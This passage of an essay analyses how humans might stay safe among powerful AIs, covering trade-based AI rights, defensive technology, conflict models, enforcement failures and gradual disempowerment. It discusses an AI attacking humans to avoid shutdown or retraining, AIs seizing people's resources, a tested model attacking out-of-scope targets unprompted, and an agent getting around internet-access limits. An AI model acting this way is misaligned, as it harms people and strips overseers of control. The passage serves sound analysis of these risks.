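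Even in the favourable case, humans would lose their influence if only the AIs grew. After two doublings, the AIs have 192 and 188 to the humans' 5, and humans can still decide the outcome. After a third, the AIs have 384 and 376, so the stronger one has more than everyone else combined. The ratio between the two AIs hasn't changed, but the gap between them is now 8, which is more than the humans' 5. To stay in the balance, humans would have to share in the growth or keep control of something neither AI could do without, such as power stations or chip factories. They would also have to hope that the two AIs did not make a deal with each other.

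*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, offers a different answer, starting from something close to Hobbes's state of nature. Humans may want to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from theirs, and an AI that expects this has a reason to disable humans first. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1 instead of 3.

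Salib and Goldstein propose to change the payoffs through trade. They would give certain AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. If trade raised the value of peace to each side from 3 to 6, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. They could still end up fighting, since each would do better to attack if it expected an attack, but they could build trust through many small deals. A promise never to shut an AI down would be less credible, because the AI would depend entirely on humans to keep their word.

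Trade can benefit both sides even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce either 100 units of research or 50 units of care in an hour, while a person can produce either 1 unit of research or 2 of care. To produce a unit of care, the AI gives up 2 units of research, while the person gives up only half a unit. If the AI trades the person 1 unit of research for each unit of care, both gain.

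Human survival is profitable to an AI only while it gains more from trading with people than it would by taking what they have. Suppose the food, land and energy that support one person could produce 100 units of value for an AI, and trading with her is worth 5. An AI that could safely seize those resources would gain 95 after losing the trade. Comparative advantage ensures that both sides can gain from trade at some price, but that price may be too low for a person to live on. Other AIs might defend her property because they want their own to be secure, in which case her rights would depend on rules that powerful AIs need among themselves. But they could also decide that respecting one another's property does not require them to respect hers, as Poland's neighbours did when they partitioned it.

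The proposal is therefore most useful early on, while humans still have a lot to sell and attacking them would be risky. It also best protects people who own something or have useful skills. A prisoner in a closed community isn't free to make contracts and has nothing she is allowed to sell, and an AI that wants the community's business will negotiate with her jailers.

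## Defensive technology in place of policing

A person who has nothing to sell to a powerful AI and no influence over a contest between AIs may still be safe if she is hard to harm. Vaccines, air filters and secure software could protect her without anyone having to bargain with or punish an attacker.

Suppose 100 groups want to carry out a mass-casualty attack, and each has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. On average, five attacks would succeed. An enforcer could reduce that to one by catching 80 of the groups in advance, which would take a great deal of searching. Better defences could achieve the same reduction without any laboratory searches by cutting each group's chance of success to 1 per cent.

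### From active shields to defensive acceleration

Eric Drexler described an early version of this idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that could build things atom by atom. He worried that somebody might release tiny machines that copied themselves and spread faster than people could react. He proposed "active shields", automated defences that would find and destroy such machines as an immune system destroys bacteria. He wanted designers to build in limits so that nobody could use a shield as a weapon.

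The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, returned to the idea in *Gaming the Future* (2022), by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller. They favour shields run by many parties that monitor each other. That is wise, because an active shield is partly a police force. Unlike an air filter, which inspects nobody, a shield that destroys dangerous machines has to decide which machines are dangerous and go wherever they are. A single party running such a shield worldwide would be doing much of the night watchman's job.

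Vitalik Buterin's essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) gives the idea its current name, defensive acceleration or "d/acc", though the "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, particularly those that work without a large central authority. He thinks freer forms of government do better where defence is easy. His examples are Switzerland, where mountains discourage invaders and the cantons hold a great deal of power, and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where people long used the terrain to stay out of reach of states.

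Buterin also distrusts the alternative of letting a decentralised group punish wrongdoers. He had advised Gitcoin Grants, a scheme that lets people direct money to projects they think benefit the public. Some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom other participants considered harmful, so he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding as well. Many people hated the proposal. He concluded that groups without a central authority find it much harder to respond to harms than to reward good work, and are more likely to make serious mistakes when they try. The antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found in every city they studied supports this conclusion.

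A group that can block a harm does not have to agree on whom to blame for it. Governments have less reason to pursue people for spreading a disease if vaccines arrive quickly, and less reason to read everyone's messages in search of hackers if computers are secure.

Buterin's follow-up, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025, also titled "d/acc: one year later"), considers what happens if people adopt only part of the programme. If they decentralise technology but neglect defence, somebody can present himself as their protector and stay in charge permanently. Hobbes used the need for protection to justify a sovereign, whereas Buterin treats it as a source of danger. If people build defences but let a central authority run them, the authority may become a threat or make mistakes. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which was slow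 to accept that COVID-19 spreads through the air. If they try to slow technology down, whoever cheats gets ahead.

### How decisive is force?

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when parties can keep coexisting without a higher authority. He defined anarchy as a system in which people can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He argued that this system is fragile, though distinct from chaos. It can give way to a hierarchy, or to a formless scramble in which nobody holds anything long enough to defend it, as he describes among fish in the open sea.

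His model relates the odds of success to the forces on each side, F₁ and F₂:

odds = (F₁ / F₂)^m.

The exponent m measures how decisive greater force is. A side with twice the force has odds of about 1.4 to 1 if m is 0.5, but 4 to 1 if m is 2.

In the model, the odds determine how the parties divide resources, which they then use to fight the next round. Suppose two parties devote the same share of their resources to force, and one starts with 10 per cent more than the other. If m is 2, the ratio of their resources grows from 1.1 to 1.21, then to 1.46, and reaches 21 after five rounds. If m is 0.5, the larger party's lead shrinks to less than 1 per cent after five rounds.

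A party may also choose to devote a larger share to fighting. Let s be the ratio of those shares and r the ratio of resources the two sides end up with. The force ratio is then s × r, so a stable division has to satisfy r = (s × r)^m, which gives

r = s^(m / (1 − m)).

If one side devotes twice as large a share of its resources to fighting as the other does, it ends up with twice the other's resources when m is 0.5 and 512 times as much when m is 0.9. When m reaches 1, no division is stable, and the side that fights harder takes everything.

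Anarchy therefore lasts only if m is low enough. Hirshleifer's other condition is that each party's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. In the simplest version of the model, each of N equal parties devotes a share m(N − 1) / (N − m) of its resources to fighting. Suppose there are 100 units of resources and m is 0.5. Two parties would each hold 50 units, spend a third on fighting and have about 33 left. Ten parties would each hold 10, spend nearly half and have only 5.3 left. If a party needs 6 to survive, ten of them cannot coexist. But if defensive technology lowered m to 0.2, each of the ten would have 8.2 left, and all could survive.

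This is a good argument for defensive technology in a polycentric order, but it applies only to defences that make extra force less useful, not to those that just multiply the defender's strength. If a wall makes each defender worth three attackers and m is still 2, an attacker with twice the defender's force has odds of (2/3)², or 0.44 to 1, and will usually lose. An attacker with six times the force has odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. The wall therefore prevents war between parties of nearly equal strength, but it doesn't stop a party that has grown far larger than the rest.

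Partial progress toward stronger defence might even be harmful. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because modest forces are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attack has an intermediate advantage, because deterrence then requires expensive forces and any war is large. If attack has a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and comparatively cheap. A world where attack is very easy may therefore become worse off before defence improves enough to make it safer. The model concerns wars between states, though, and an engineered plague could be quick and still catastrophic.

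Papazyan (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about anarchy in general. In a model where families accumulate power and use it to win conflicts over resources, unchecked competition in a large society nearly always leaves power with a few families.

### When both sides invest more

In Hirshleifer's formula, the outcome doesn't change if both sides double their forces, because only the ratio between them matters. That is an assumption, and Hirshleifer had already pointed out in 1989 that another family of formulas uses the difference between the forces instead. AI may let both attackers and defenders multiply their efforts many times over, so it is important to know which side would benefit.

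Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that in two different kinds of conflict, growing investment first helps the attacker and then the defender. A country that can afford to fortify only half its border gains little, because the enemy can go around the fortifications. Fortifying the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful. In 1940 Germany invaded France through Belgium. France had not extended the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

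The other case is software. Suppose a program has N hidden flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random and a defender finds D, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. As long as neither side has found them all, the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D) / N.

If a system has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find two, the attacker can expect to have found 1.6 that the defender missed. That number rises to 2.5 when each finds five, then falls back to 1.6 when each finds eight and to zero when each finds all ten.

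The defender eventually wins because the number of gaps is limited and a covered gap stays closed. Missile defence lacks the second feature. If each of a ship's interceptors has an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target, two missiles will get through on average when ten are fired against ten interceptors, and 20 will get through when 100 are fired against 100, so the ship becomes less safe as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fill the air with enough interceptors to change this, although they think swarms of defensive drones might.

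Some people doubt that technology changes the offense-defense balance much, since the death rate from conflict shows no clear trend over several centuries in which weapons changed enormously. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that the death rate does not measure the balance, because it also depends on how often people choose to fight. Nuclear weapons make it very easy to destroy a city, but nobody has used one in war since 1945.

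### Finding and fixing flaws in software

Computer security is where defenders have the best chance of covering every gap, and recent evidence shows both sides scaling up very quickly.

In 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used software. The finalists' systems found 54 of them and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software, and supplied patches for 11.

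By April 2026, general-purpose AI models could find software flaws. Mozilla, for example, released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws found with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that finding so many flaws helps the defender, because an attacker with the same AI can no longer exploit the ones Mozilla has fixed.

Attackers have improved too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete every step, and did so in three of ten attempts. No defenders responded to the simulated attack, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded network. In September 2026 The Next Web reported on the institute's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, which were run with OpenAI's cyberattack filters switched off.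 Without being asked, Astra attacked targets outside its task through the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Defenders have to get flaws patched as well as find them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as closed once the defender knows about it. But if the defender finds ten flaws and users install patches for only six, an attacker who finds the same ten can still use four. A browser that updates itself may be safe within days, while a hospital may run the same old scanner for ten years. AI has made it much easier to find flaws and write patches, but has done less to get old equipment replaced.

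The model also leaves out new flaws, which programmers and AI systems add all the time. One way to prevent them is to prove mathematically that software meets its specification. The small operating-system core seL4 has such a proof, and in a DARPA test, professional hackers given control of one part of a helicopter's computer could not break through seL4 to the rest. The proof covers only what the specification describes, and until recently such proofs took experts years. If AI systems can write them quickly, defenders could eliminate whole classes of flaws at once instead of finding them one by one.

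The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find the same flaws only by chance. If both use the same AI model, their findings will probably overlap more than that, which Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate would help the defender. A defender benefits from sharing the attacker's blind spots, even though shared blind spots weaken a group of monitors. But whoever searches first has the advantage, so defenders need access to a new AI model before attackers have it.

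The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives defenders time to prepare. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so an ability becomes available to everyone roughly when an open-weight model that has it is released. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to eight months, so defenders who see what a closed model can do have about that long before everyone has the same ability. Anthropic tried to use this time by giving Mythos Preview first to organisations that maintain important software.

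Eight months is enough to update most browsers and phones, but not to rebuild the control systems of power stations. The approach also lets a few AI companies decide who receives protection first, even though the defence is meant to be decentralised. Open-weight models pose a threat, but they can also help defenders. Hugging Face used one to analyse the attack on its systems after commercial safety filters blocked the work.

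### Making epidemics harder to start

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later work, but their reasoning can be extended to such attacks. A vaccine usually protects against one pathogen or a few related ones, while an attacker can choose among a vast number, perhaps including some that nobody has seen before, so defenders could never stockpile a vaccine for each. But most of the worst candidates would have to spread through shared air, and the number of buildings is finite, so cleaning the air in them comes closer to defending everywhere an attacker could strike.

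Such a defence can stop an outbreak without being perfect. Suppose each person with a new disease infects five others. One case then leads to nearly 10 million new cases in the tenth round of infection. If ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light stop 60 per cent of infections, each person infects two others, and the tenth round has about 1,000 cases. If tests and masks then stop 55 per cent of the remaining infections, each person infects an average of 0.9 others, and the outbreak dies out.

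Buterin imagines a city in 2042 that works this way. Wastewater monitoring detects most outbreaks early. When one gets through, filters in buildings slow it down, and pocket air testers show people when to put on a mask. Nobody is ordered to follow this advice, and only about 60 per cent of people do, but that is enough. In *My techno-optimism*, he sets the goal of having a vaccine within a month of a pandemic's start that people around the world can make locally and give themselves.

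Authorising a vaccine within a month of sequencing a virus would be a huge improvement. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. If cases double every five days, they grow 64-fold in a month, and within eleven months the virus would run out of people to infect.

A determined attacker would look for a way past these defences. If he made a pathogen that would normally spread from each case to 12 people instead of five, the same measures would still let each case infect more than two others. He could also release it in many cities at once, or choose one that spreads by another route. Defence also invites free-riding, because someone who pays to clean the air in a café mostly protects strangers. This problem is easier to solve than getting someone to punish a violator,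 because national building codes can require filters, as they already require fire exits, and nobody has to confront a dangerous enemy.

How much defence people need depends on how many others could make such a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models. Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. So few people succeeded in either group that the difference is not meaningful.

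The results on individual tasks are less reassuring. People with AI did better at four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In growing cells, for example, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to a 2.6-fold increase.

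The trial suggests that practical skill was still a barrier for novices in summer 2025. It doesn't show that the barrier remains, because AI models have improved a great deal since then and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have been published. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the skills the novices lacked. Air filters would be useful whether or not the barrier remains, which is a good reason to install them before anyone settles the question.

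### One undefendable weapon

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) raises the most serious objection to relying on defence. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce. In one example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have released the same energy with a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. If only one in 10 million of today's 8 billion people chose to use such a device each year, the world would lose up to 800 cities a year, and no plausible building code would protect them.

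Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless they leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited ability to stop individuals from doing things nearly everyone opposes, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Leaving it would require much stronger preventive policing, global governance or both. Bostrom describes an extreme form of such policing, in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and sound for machines to analyse. He does not claim to know that such devastating technology is possible, and he recognises that this kind of surveillance could itself produce a tyranny.

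Buterin cites the freedom tag as an example of what happens when people pursue safety without decentralisation. He concedes that defence won't work in every domain and that nobody wants to live in body armour, but argues that strong defence in some domains can offset weak defence in others.

This reply fails if attackers can choose the weakest domain. Strong cyber defences, for example, would not deter a terrorist with Bostrom's device. Suppose defences hold an attacker's chance of success to 1 per cent in four domains, but he has a 60 per cent chance in the fifth. His average chance across the five is about 13 per cent, but if he can choose the fifth, his actual chance is 60 per cent.

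The reply works better where an attacker must get past several defences. If a weapon works 60 per cent of the time, but the attacker must first steal its design from a secure computer and has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, his overall chance of success falls to 6 per cent. Defence in one domain can also limit the damage from an attack in another. Buterin notes that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so communities that could grow food and generate power without outside supplies would lose fewer people.

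Strong defences would also let enforcers concentrate on the threats that remain. If 100 inspectors no longer have to deal with hackers or ordinary viruses, they can all watch the few laboratories and materials needed for the weapon that nobody can stop. This is probably the best case for the reply, but it reduces policing and doesn't replace it. It also works only if the weapon requires something rare enough to watch. If the weapon requires only metal, glass and a battery, the inspectors would have to watch everyone, and a plural order would have to do so in every country.

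No such weapon is known to exist, which is somewhat reassuring, but the people who design defences cannot prove that nobody will ever find one.

### A would-be ruler with good defences

A small country that can shoot down cheap drones and repair its own software is harder to conquer, so good defences should make it harder to become ruler by force. They also reduce the demand for a protector. But the strongest party can use them too. If a government can make its data centres safe from hackers and missiles, its rivals can no longer threaten the sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on. That government could then develop a superintelligence behind its defences and act only once nobody could resist.

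Buterin admits in *My techno-optimism* that defending people against disease, hackers and misinformation does not deal with superintelligent AI. He doubts that many AI systems would keep each other in check on their own. He cites his experience with Ethereum, whose developers tried to stop any single program from running more than half the network. The most popular program's share fell from over 70 per cent to under 45, but only through deliberate effort. He fears that once AIs are more powerful than humans, no force could restore the balance. He hopes instead that people will gradually merge with AI, starting with tools that keep a human closely involved and then linking brains directly to computers.

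Most of the defences would take time to build. Buterin reports that his strongest critics came from AI safety. They thought that general AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which would leave too little time to build a safer world first. He partly accepts the point. In the 2025 essay he discusses holding people, preferably users, legally liable for harm done with AI, and he has also suggested a way to pause AI chips that would need several parties' signatures.

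### Who controls the defences

Defensive technology helps least in the closed community, and may make things worse. If rescuers now need three soldiers for each of the community's guards, and cheap defensive drones raise that to ten, a neighbour who was reluctant to help will not intervene. Secure software would keep outsiders from reading the leaders' records, and a community that made its own food and medicine would have little to fear from a boycott. All of this would trap the people inside even if the leaders installed it for honest reasons.

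Buterin recognises part of this problem. He quotes a Chinese proverb, that the sky is high and the emperor is far away, to explain why even despotic empires once left people some practical freedom. But he adds that this distance also let local strongmen steal and oppress. In his later essay he says he wants defence to resemble Switzerland or Zomia rather than the castles of medieval lords. Zomia's mountains protected anyone who could climb them, whereas a castle protected its lord from the king, from his neighbours and from the peasants whose crops he took.

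It therefore matters whether a defence protects individuals or only the group. A vaccinated woman is safer whatever her leaders think of her, and an encrypted phone may let her contact someone outside the group. Cryptography can also let her prove that she is a citizen of a particular country without revealing who she is. A government willing to take refugees could use this to reserve a place for her before she leaves, without putting her name on a list that an informer might read, though her leaders could still search her room and take the phone.

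Defensive technology could help people more after they have fled. Many of the people of Zomia had fled states in the valleys, and they could live in small groups because armies had trouble reaching them. If a few hundred refugees could protect a settlement against raiders and disease without joining a larger power, they would not need another country to admit them, though they would still need land.

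## Coordination failure and triggers agreed in advance

Defensive technology leaves fewer attacks to stop, but someone must still stop them. Even if many parties are strong enough to do so, they may leave a violation alone for years because each waits for another to act or because they disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule. A single careless member can undo the work of all the others. A party that stops to enforce a rule may also fall behind rivals that carry on.

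### Waiting for a volunteer

Adding enforcers can make it less likely that any of them acts. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed a game he called the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough. Suppose that stopping a violation is worth 100 to each of N parties and costs 20 to any party that acts. A party that acts gets 80. A party that waits gets 100 if somebody else acts and nothing otherwise. If every party waits with the same probability q, acting and waiting are equally good when

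q^(N − 1) = 20/100.

The chance that everyone waits is then q^N, which is 4 per cent with two parties, 13 per cent with five and 17 per cent with ten.

This is pure second-order free-riding, since no party needs help from the others. But the parties in the game are identical and cannot talk, whereas real parties can agree on who should go first, and one of them often has the strongest reason to. In December 2016 Yahya Jammeh, the president of the Gambia, lost an election and then refused to leave office. Senegal, the Gambia's only neighbour, was already receiving refugees. It led the troops that West African states sent in, and Jammeh went into exile within days. His army was small and did not resist, so the case provides little evidence about removing a strong ruler.

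### The Responsibility to Protect

At a United Nations summit in 2005, the world's governments agreed on a principle called the Responsibility to Protect. Every state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The governments also said they were ready to act through the Security Council, case by case, when a state manifestly fails to do so. This is the nearest thing the world has to a universal harm floor, and there is no sovereign above the states to enforce it. The Council can authorise force only if at least nine of its 15 members vote in favour and none of Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States vetoes it.

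In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on the Libyan city of Benghazi, where he had threatened to hunt down the rebels. The UN Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, with ten votes in favour and five abstentions. Western aircraft attacked two days later and continued until rebels had overthrown Gaddafi and, in October, killed him. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the threat to civilians had been overstated and that a limited mission to protect them had drifted into regime change. The enforcers had acted in time, but nobody could hold them to their mandate. Libya then went through years of civil war.

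Russia and China, which had abstained on Libya, vetoed a resolution that October condemning the Syrian government's attacks on protesters. Russia cited Libya as a reason, though it had others, including an alliance with Syria and a naval base there. The UN human rights office later estimated that more than 306,000 civilians died in the first ten years of Syria's civil war.

Syria also shows how hard it is to agree on whether someone has crossed a line. In 2012 Barack Obama said that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line" for the United States. A year later a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Western governments blamed the Syrian government, while Russia blamed the rebels. Britain's parliament voted against joining a strike and Obama turned to Congress for approval, but the threat was serious enough that Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Inspectors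 oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes. In 2017 UN-backed investigators found the government responsible for another sarin attack, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

In Sudan, establishing the facts was less of an obstacle. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, besieged the city of El Fasher from 2024. The UN Security Council demanded an end to the siege, UN investigators recommended a force to protect civilians, and in January 2025 the United States declared that the group had committed genocide. Nobody sent a force, and the city fell in October 2025. The group's fighters killed large numbers of civilians. The United Arab Emirates has faced credible accusations of arming the group, which it denies.

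AI could remove one excuse for this record, because a government that can send machines instead of soldiers risks fewer of its own people. But that lower risk would not have persuaded Russia to abandon Syria, and it would have made going beyond the mandate in Libya easier.

### The lowest dike

Hirshleifer described a different problem in a 1983 article, *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*. He imagined a circular island called Anarchia, where each landowner builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone, so the island's protection is

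min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

where each x is the height of one owner's dike. He contrasted this with "best-shot" goods, where only the largest contribution matters. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit saves everybody.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is largely a weakest-link good, because an attacker can buy from the most careless supplier. Designing a vaccine is closer to a best-shot good, and should be easier in a plural order, because one capable party can do the work for everyone. Universal screening becomes less likely as the number of countries grows. If each country independently has a 98 per cent chance of screening properly, the chance that all do is 90 per cent with five countries, 36 per cent with 50 and 2 per cent with 195.

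Free-riding is less of a problem on Anarchia than one might expect, because an owner who neglects his own dike floods his own land. But nobody gains by building higher than the lowest dike, so the owners can get stuck at any height. In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested a game with this structure, in which players chose an effort from 1 to 7 and the lowest choice determined how much everyone benefited. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice fell to 1 within a few rounds, but most pairs who kept playing together reached 7.

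When everyone's safety depends on the weakest member, richer members can sometimes pay to strengthen it. Wealthy countries helped to pay for smallpox vaccination in poorer ones because the virus threatened everyone as long as it survived anywhere. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. This kind of help works when the weakest member lacks money or skill, but not when a government profits from hosting AI laboratories that other countries would shut down.

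### A race that is hard to leave alone

Competition can stop parties from acting even when they agree about the danger. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The other two steps depend on action by rivals and governments.

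Some of those rivals and governments disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, and the Associated Press reported that Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Staff had also been raising the alarm. Days before Amodei's essay, NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had quit and warned that AI could kill all humans.

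Anthropic set its own trigger by promising to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, Semafor reported. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

OpenAI has twice paused on its own. Axios reported that it paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and the Press Trust of India reported a broader pause in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes every unilateral pause impossible. But both followed trouble with OpenAI's own systems, for which others could hold it responsible. A company has less reason to stop for a danger that is still hypothetical and that its rivals would create anyway.

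Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model when two rival blocs would keep an agreement to restrain AI. Keeping it is worth 1 to each bloc. Let W be the value of winning an unrestrained race, d the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first bloc to break the agreement wins. Losing is worth nothing, and so is a catastrophe. Neither bloc gains by breaking the agreement if

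W × (1 − d) × w < 1.

If W is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as the first party to break it has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If W rises to 2, that limit falls to 56 per cent. A higher risk of catastrophe makes the agreement more stable. If d rises to one third while W stays at 2, the limit goes back up to 75 per cent.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat to annihilation, which makes cheating more tempting. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, W is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, a bloc with a 70 per cent chance of winning can expect 0.9 × (0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 1.03. It would therefore break an agreement that is stable in the original model. The most practical way to prevent this is to lower w. If each bloc can discover a breach within days and respond, the one that cheats first gains only a small head start.

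### Losing influence when nobody breaks a rule

Enforcers have someone to act against when the threat is a captor, an attacker or a would-be ruler. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future even if no such party exists.

On their account, economies and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, through actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because they need human labour. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens.

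People could lose influence to AI without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that lets AI make them. Companies and individuals invest less in human skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes AI replace them sooner. People may grow richer, at least at first, while their influence shrinks. Later, AI systems might outbid them for land and energy. If people's share of economic decisions shrank by a twentieth each year, it would fall to 60 per cent of its starting level after ten years and 21 per cent after thirty, without anyone committing a violation in any of those years.

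Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict and collective action. He says their argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major upheavals before it arrives. The calls to slow down in 2026 fit his view. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, making resistance harder the longer people waited. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but less reason to expect it to succeed once people no longer have jobs from which to strike.

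Where no clear threshold for action exists, governments could set one in advance. They might agree now to share AI profits more widely if labour's share of income falls below, say, 45 per cent. Statisticians could measure that, and no one would have to prove wrongdoing. But by the time the payment was due, workers would have lost much of their power to insist on it.

### Bargaining through AI delegates

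Many of these failures happen because people cannot make or keep a deal that would leave them all better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining took little money or effort, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, suggests in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI delegates could make such settlements much more feasible. In one of his examples, a delegate asks diesel trucks for a high price to use the street because its owner's child has asthma. Each truck's delegate then decides whether to pay or take another route.

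Suppose a factory's smoke costs each of 10,000 residents 10, and a filter costs 60,000. The residents would gain by paying 6 each for the filter. But if finding one another and reaching agreement costs another 5 each, the total of 11 is more than the smoke costs them, and the smoke continues. If AI delegates cut the cost of coordinating to 0.05 each, the residents can buy the filter. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, predicts that such agents will dramatically reduce these costs in digital markets.

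Enforcers could use delegates in the same way. Suppose a rescue costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of five governments. None will pay for it alone, but all gain if each pays 2. Their delegates could quickly draft a contract that binds nobody until all five have signed, so no government risks paying alone. In a post, the research organisation Forethought claims more broadly that near-term AI could help groups find such deals and hold each other to account.

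Easier negotiation doesn't remove the reason to bluff, though. One of the five governments could pretend that the rescue is worth only 1 to it, hoping the others will pay more. Krier considers a similar problem with homeowners who demand absurd prices from a developer. He suggests that they privately state the least they would accept and let software combine the answers into one offer. Exaggerating would then risk losing the deal, and people who kept doing it would pay a fee based on the price they claimed.

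But in 1990 George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that when each person has a veto and only that person knows what a deal is worth to them, the chance of completing even a worthwhile deal can fall towards zero as the group grows. In a large group, one person's exaggeration hardly changes the outcome, so everyone is tempted to exaggerate. Krier's fee might counter this, but only if somebody can collect it.

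A reader commenting on the essay at the Cosmos Institute objected that people with more powerful agents could cheat the payment system, and that even honest bargaining might favour the rich. Krier proposes that governments or philanthropists provide basic agents for people who cannot afford them. That would not help a woman in a closed community whose leaders could ban her agent or choose it for her.

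Krier concedes that the scheme needs a state, because somebody has to enforce the contracts and because an attacker with a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with". He also accepts that no outside enforcer can hold a ruler to a bargain, although he hopes that public records would discourage cheating. AI delegates could therefore help enforcers divide the work, but cannot replace the enforcers.

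### Making silence set off the response

Parties can also bargain before a crisis, when none of them knows who the violator will be. They can decide what counts as a violation and what the consequences will be. They can also decide what happens if they later disagree, which may matter more.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a trigger agreed in advance. Russia or China could normally veto new UN sanctions, so the agreement allowed a participant to complain that Iran had broken its promises. The old sanctions would then return in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, which meant that a veto could only help bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The trigger got around the Russian and Chinese vetoes, but it could not make either country enforce the sanctions, and both called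 the move invalid and refused to recognise it.

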